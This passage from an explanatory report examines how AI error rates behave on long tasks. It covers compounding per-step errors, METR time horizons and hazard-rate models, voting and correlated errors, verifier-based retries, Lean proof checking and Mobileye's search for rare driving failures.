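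Several of the more alarming results are ratios, such as the rise in error relative to its starting level or the share of errors that are severe. These ratios can get worse even as every type of error becomes rarer, because the common errors disappear fastest. That would still matter to a user who trusts the model because it is usually right.

All the average errors in the table are above 5%, while the dispute about the long tail is mostly about error rates of 0.1% to 0.001%. The largest model in the table has 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillions in the largest current models.

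## Experiments on errors that add up over long tasks

Error rates far below 5% are hard to measure with single questions because failures are so rare. They show up more clearly in long tasks, where many small chances of error add up. AI agents, models that carry out a task one action at a time, may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks the result.

### The basic model

As in the earlier chip-making example, suppose each step succeeds with the same probability, p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake spoils the task. An agent's chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. To find the longest task it can complete with a success rate of s, we set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

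n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% success per step and even odds of finishing, n is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Even a small error rate per step makes a long enough task likely to fail. An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a similar argument in a 2023 debate to claim that models that write one token at a time are doomed.

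The same formula also gives reason for optimism, since cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes feasible tasks ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that a test of single steps can hide this gain. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, progress looks like it is slowing, but the feasible task length doubles each time.

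This doesn't reduce the compute needed for each extra nine of reliability. If halving the error per step takes ten times the compute, so does doubling the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate. If the error per step couldn't fall below some minimum, task length would be limited too. An agent that could never get below 0.1% error per step could complete at most 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, and ten steps with a 99% chance.

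### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures the length of a task by the time a person would need, because real tasks don't divide into equal steps. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 software and research tasks. METR estimated each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate.

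Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of a task, given none so far. Task length is measured by how long the work would take a human. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

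The best model in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 99% horizon would have been about 51 seconds. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, adding another nine of reliability on tasks of a given length, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two years.

Ord's curve seemed to fit the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but Ord did not test this formally. There were already signs of a poorer fit on shorter tasks. Ord's curve predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at a quarter to a sixth.

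In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, gives the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. For AI agents k came out at about 0.6, with little change as models improved, and for people it was about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the difference is large at both ends:

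| | Constant hazard rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The falling hazard rate may also be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. An agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The hazard rate is constant within each task, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because nearly all the two-hour successes are easy tasks.

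Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how general the problem is. A curve that seems to have a k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose true k is any number 0.6 or higher, so the hazard rate could be falling, constant or rising.

### How accuracy changes during a task

Sinha and colleagues looked at individual steps instead, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model is given a dictionary that assigns each of its five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

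The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and most got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Every model's accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

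To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns. When the history contained only correct answers, the largest models they tried, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When it contained wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, which can include continuing a run of mistakes. Increasing model size overcame the difficulty of a long history but did not remove self-conditioning.

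Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more additions in a single turn, with at least 80% success, than models that answered directly. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. No model that answered directly got beyond six, including one with a trillion parameters. By the formula above, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about 99.99% success per addition. How a model was trained and used mattered far more here than its size. However, a model can add numbers in any order, so this is easier than a task in which each step depends on the last.

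In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in an agent playing ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They paused the game partway through and inserted failed actions and error messages into the agent's history, leaving the game unchanged. Three failures lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by about 6 points, so most of the harm came from the longer history.

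*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell steeply, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Among the six open models, accuracy correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (0.36), and with so few models, that correlation could be due to chance. The three commercial models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

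The fall from 58% to 44% does not show that the hazard rate rises, because the averages include runs in which the agent had already made a mistake, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered. If a wrong balance carries over into later steps, average accuracy falls during a run even when the chance of a first mistake stays the same.

Another of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence of a rising hazard rate. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to find each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. If the hazard rate were constant, its success rate with 16 links would be the square of its rate with eight, or 76%. Two other large models also did worse with 16 links than a constant hazard rate would predict. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large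 gap.

Mittal nevertheless describes the overall decline as geometric, meaning it has a constant rate, because a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The projections for longer tasks are unreliable. Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from an average of 61% per step, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is about 2%.

Shortening the history made the decline steeper in Mittal's tasks, but removing earlier turns helped in the running-sum task. This is probably because a running sum requires only the latest total, while other tasks may depend on something the agent worked out much earlier.

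### Random and systematic errors

An agent can sometimes get past an error by trying again, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on each question to measure how often they repeat the same mistake. They split the error into bias, which comes from giving the same wrong answer each time, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different tries. For example, a model that always picks B when the answer is A has only bias.

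The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This pattern also appeared within single questions, so the fact that harder questions take longer can't fully explain it. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its errors were more random, though its accuracy was about the same.

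In the Qwen3 family, total error fell with model size at every level of difficulty. The share of error that was random also fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. The random share can rise even when both bias and variance shrink. For example, if bias falls from 30 points to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, the random share doubles from 25% to 50%.

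A model whose answers to a hard question vary may already be able to find the right one. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging many answers reduces the variance. Averaging is much less useful to an agent that has just sent an email or deleted a file, because it can't take the action back and try again.

### A few decisive steps

The main objection to the basic model is that steps are not equally risky. In a contract, choosing the wrong party's name can ruin the document, while the next "of the" is almost certain to be right. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, therefore use two error rates. Out of n tokens, k are key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest are nearly automatic:

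P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much smaller rate on the others. What matters most is how k grows as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which introduced the model, considers several possibilities. The table below assumes 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, a 1% error rate on each and no errors elsewhere:

| How the number of key tokens grows | Success at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
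|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| As the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| As the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all after the first 1,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first row is the basic model with a different p. It assumes that key tokens make up a constant share of a text, and the evidence also describes them as a share, about 5% to 10%. The objection holds only if that share shrinks as texts get longer. This may be true of an essay that settles its main facts early, but it is less plausible for an agent that handles 100 separate customer orders, each with its own decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that long tasks remain hard wherever the number of hard decisions grows with length.

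They also argue that developers can fix the common kinds of failure one by one because failures repeat. Two types of error message account for 86% of failures on a well-known programming test. However, one of them appears whenever a program gives a wrong answer, so it may cover many causes. Rare kinds of failure are also hard to find. By their own rough estimate, discovering five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and discovering ten more takes about 220 times as many.

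In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks: small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula, which also has two adjustable numbers, fitted the accuracy of three reasoning models well on most tasks. If they are right, errors should be very rare at first and then become common quite quickly.

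### Recovering from mistakes

Agents can also correct their mistakes, which the basic model rules out. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs in *When to Intervene?*. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Three agents on desktop tasks recovered from between 46% and 66% of their errors. A web agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 33%, though on different tasks.

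Recovery at this rate only about doubles an agent's 50% horizon. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 52% of those errors, fatal errors occur on 0.48% of steps, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to about 143. To gain a whole nine of reliability through recovery alone, which means cutting the fatal error rate tenfold, the agent would have to repair 90% of its errors.

Scaling might also make recovery harder. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting. If an older model repaired 90% of its errors, and a better one made a tenth as many but repaired only half of them, the fatal error rate would fall by half rather than by 90%.

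### Measuring the hazard rate

The shape of the hazard rate determines how much a more accurate model gains on long tasks. Zhao's analysis gives two ways to measure it, and the last row here follows from the Weibull formula:

| | Falling (k = 0.6) | Constant (k = 1) | Rising (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two attempts at a task both succeed, compared with success on tasks twice as long | lower | equal | higher |
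| Chance of getting a whole task right, compared with the square of the chance of getting its first half right | higher | equal | lower |
| Increase in task length from cutting the hazard rate tenfold | 46 times | 10 times | 3 times |

Comparing repeated attempts works because it reveals how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 1% if it is hard, or 41% on average. The success rate on two-hour tasks is also 41%, as expected with a constant hazard rate.

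Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

The test also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task, but Zhao's own experiments show that this can be false. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of sums, taking the numbers for each step from lists in the prompt. It got every step right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain was 24 steps long, but got those same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs when the chain was 48 steps long. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs with the first 48 steps right fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew to 96 steps.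 The longer lists seem to have caused most of the loss in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b. If a benchmark records only whether the agent finished, this effect would look like a rising hazard rate.

Checking progress within a run avoids this difficulty. For each problem, Zhao compared the chance of getting all 48 steps right with the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the first figure was about 50 percentage points lower than the second, so the hazard rate was higher in the second half for at least some problems. When the model received the second half as a new task, with the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

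Zhao tested only one size of each model, so it remains unclear whether scaling changes the shape of the hazard rate or only lowers it. Researchers could find out by running the same problems at two lengths on several sizes of one model and recording at a fixed step whether each run is still correct.

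## Experiments with checking, voting and targeted data

Most of the error rates so far come from a single model answering each question once. Developers can also ask a model the same question several times, run a program that checks its answers, or retrain it on the kinds of cases it gets wrong. So even if a single model's error rate stops falling at some level, a product built around that model may have a lower one.

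### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time, independently on each try. A majority of three tries is wrong if exactly two are wrong (3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%) or if all three are (0.1%), so the error rate falls to 2.8%. Five tries bring it to 0.9% and eleven to 0.03%. If error followed a power law in training compute with an exponent of 0.3, using eleven times as much would only halve the original 10% error rate.

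Voting helps much less when the errors are not independent. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate, with half of the errors coming from questions it always gets wrong and the other half occurring at random. Taking the majority answer from three tries then reduces the error rate to 5.8%, and no number of tries can bring it below 5%. Voting also lowers accuracy on any question the model usually gets wrong. If the model has a 40% chance of being right on each try, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

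Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much the share of correct votes varies. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between two voters is ρ, then

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

By this measure, N voters with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters, which is never more than 1/ρ. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models from nine developers, so those models are equivalent to about two independent voters.

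In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which limits what voting can correct. Weaker models outvoting the best one may also explain part of the shortfall.

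Voting, like any method that picks one of the models' answers, fails when every model is wrong. Chen ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model missed. Such methods could therefore get at most 94.8% of these problems right, although with so few failures the true ceiling could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%, and some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key. All the models failed on the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they were asked without multiple-choice options.

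Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this ceiling. Suppose three models each fail half of the questions, and every pair fails a quarter of them together. All three might fail the same quarter of the questions, or there might be no question that all three fail.

Getting close to the ceiling is also hard. On a mixture of easier tests, Chen's best model scored 92.3%, and choosing a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have scored 96.7%. A program trained to choose a model for each question closed 9% of that gap, and three others, all more powerful, closed none of it.

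Voting may help less as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Choosing a varied group of models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

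### A million steps without a mistake

Voting has had its most striking success on a very long, very simple task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 50% chance of getting through the first 693 without an error.

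Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each copy received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next copy. This kept the history short, so earlier mistakes and a long context could not affect later moves.

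For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, and each try is right with probability p, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. This table gives the smallest lead that makes the whole solution at least 90% likely to be perfect:

| Success per try | Lead needed | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
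|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% |

If each try is 99.9% accurate, a lead of two votes would give only a 35% chance of success. Raising the lead to three adds about half to the cost and cuts the error rate per move a thousandfold. No scaling exponent in this report implies nearly as large a reduction in errors for the same increase in cost.

The system solved the puzzle without an error, partly because it discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or badly formatted, which made it rarer for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

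One move still took 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for it, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The correct answer eventually won. If the misreading had been more common than the correct reading on that move, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such move in a million would ruin the solution.

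The puzzle is a favourable case. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. A few lines describe everything relevant about the position, all the moves are about equally hard, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and that nobody knows how many important tasks can be split up like this. In a preliminary experiment, models split up long multiplications themselves and voted on each split. They got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. A legal dispute or a research project would be much harder to split into steps that each have one correct answer.

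### Trying again until a check passes

A program that can check whether an answer is right is more useful than a majority vote, because only one try has to be right. If three independent tries each have a 10% chance of error, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time, whereas a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

For a single problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially. If each try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the average over many problems often falls only as a power law. Let f(p) describe how the problems are distributed by their success rate. The average failure rate is then

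∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), so nearly all the remaining failures come from problems where p is about 1/k or less. If f(p) is proportional to p^(r − 1) near zero, the share of such problems is proportional to 1/kʳ, and so is the average failure rate.

The simplest example has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Here r is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1):

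| Tries | Failure on one problem with 10% success per try | Average failure with evenly spread success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 9 | 39% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 999 | practically zero | 0.1% |

At r = 1, each further nine takes ten times as many tries. If more of the problems are nearly impossible, r is smaller and the multiplier is larger. At r = 0.3, each further nine takes about 2,200 times as many tries.

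Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against data from seven small language models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that each tried 128 mathematics problems up to 10,000 times per problem. With more attempts, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. The success rates clustered near zero, as predicted.

The mathematics is almost the same as for Hutter's counting learner, except that problems a model rarely solves take the place of cases that rarely occur. Repeated sampling therefore has its own long tail, and if the model can never solve some problems, the error rate also has a floor. Scaling can help with both. If a larger model raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in 1,000, solving it by repeated sampling takes a thousandth as many attempts on average.

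The checker also has to be very good, and hard problems need a stricter one as well as more tries. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. The checker will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. On a problem that the model solves half the time, about 99% of the answers the same checker accepted would be right.

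### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best checker of any difficult field. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify everyone else's results.

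AI has made that bottleneck worse by producing proofs faster than experts can read them. OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August its model was also doing much of the checking work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports ten new results that took about $2,000 worth of tokens to find. The model then wrote each argument in Lean.

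Other systems work in a similar way. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom, translates a problem into Lean and looks for a proof, while a separate program verifies each step, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last entry on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise. The proof is 13 million lines long, and Lean would have rejected it if any step were unjustified.

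A model that constantly makes mistakes can therefore produce extremely reliable proofs. Its errors become rejected attempts, which use computing time without misleading anyone.

Errors got through where this check was missing in OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the manuscripts as results from an internal model, and about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Three in 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day, so it is a poor estimate of how many of the unchecked papers are wrong.

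According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead.

Someone also has to check that the Lean statement means the same thing as the statement in the paper. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass, so people would notice this mistake, but they might miss one that made the theorem easier to prove than intended. An expert can usually check a statement quickly, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's system has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

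The kernel can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Using several kernels is a form of voting, but these are built to fail for different reasons. One has a machine-checked proof of its consistency. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both.

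### Finding failures before fixing them

A car can't try a junction 1,000 times and keep the attempt that worked, so Mobileye tries to improve the training data instead. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (May 2026) proposed separating the task of finding failures from the task of fixing them. They describe their own company's tools and give no figures for how much the tools reduce errors.

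Because ordinary training minimises average loss, it does little to correct a network that fails whenever it meets a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would rather minimise the loss on the worst scenario:

minimise over networks [ maximum over scenarios ( average loss over variations of the scenario ) ]

Taking the maximum over scenarios finds the weakness. Averaging within each scenario keeps one blurred frame or wrong label from dominating the training.

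Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes an AI agent called Meteor that examines a failure and proposes a cause, for example that the network overlooks pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, with queries such as "feet hidden by car hood", and runs the network on them. If the network does much worse than usual on these scenes, they become training data. When there are too few recordings, a simulator called Genario generates more, varying the obstacles, light and weather.

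Under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own noise model, Meteor could help a lot. In the earlier example, a case that made up one in 100,000 training examples took about 10 million steps to learn. If Meteor raised its share to one in 1,000, it would take about 1,000 steps. Their comparison with plain scaling is less fair, because it again uses an exponent of 0.1. They calculate that cutting loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times the data and parameters. With Chinchilla's data exponents, it would take between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ times the data, which is still infeasible.

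The method depends on the tail consisting of a manageable number of scenarios that an agent can name. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think it does, while Wentworth's argument about interacting subsystems implies that it doesn't. Mobileye excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur, so the method can't eliminate accidents caused by such events. A convincing test would train one copy of a network on Meteor's selections and another on an equal number of random clips, then compare them on rare scenarios that Meteor had never searched for.

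### Where checking is cheap

The tasks where AI can add nines without a better model are mostly those where checking an answer costs much less than producing it:

| Task | Available check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean's kernel | The theorem is not the intended one |
| Puzzle with fixed rules | A short program | The model never finds a solution |
| Software | Automatic tests | Faults in situations the tests leave out |
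| Recorded fact | A search | The source is wrong or out of date |
| Medical diagnosis | Further tests, or how the patient fares | The answer comes too late |
| Driving | Little time for any check before acting | The car misjudges the scene |
| Strategy or open-ended advice | An expert's opinion | The expert shares the mistake |

Checks in the lower rows often need a person, which removes much of the saving. Robotaxi companies, for example, keep remote staff to help cars that get stuck. A second AI model is cheaper, but it may get the same things wrong as the first, as the models tested on Colombian law did.

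Many jobs also have parts that belong in different rows of the table. An agent that builds a booking system for a clinic can test whether the program runs, but not whether the clinic's staff described their needs correctly. With better automatic checks, a larger share of the remaining errors would come from the instructions, and neither voting nor proofs can detect those.

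## Benchmark results across successive frontier models

Voting and proof checking reduce errors without changing the model. Developers also release stronger models every few months, and repeated testing can show whether each one is more dependable than the last. The best-known results come from METR, whose data Ord used for the half-life model.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

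METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient summary, not an account of how a model's reasoning fails.

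A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

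### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

Models' 50% time horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, estimates them at about four minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024.

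Some of that acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes growth look faster. In the original set, a few tasks could strongly affect a model's estimate. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from computer security contests, and suggests that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

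By early 2026 the enlarged task set was also nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

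METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that progress was still fast but becoming harder to measure. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

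METR's tests of individual models show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

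One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. But we can't tell from a single round of judgment tasks whether judgment is improving more slowly or just started from a lower level. METR had earlier found similar exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

METR warns against taking its graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, as *Against the METR graph* in Transformer describes people often doing. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and its timings are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed all of their work instead of relying on an automatic score.

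### Does the 80% horizon keep up?

If reliability grows in step with capability, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons should stay the same as both grow. The first three rows below use METR's original tasks, and most of their figures are collected in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The last two rows use the enlarged task set and come from METR's March 2026 analysis of its own methods.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
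|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, easy failures removed | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 |

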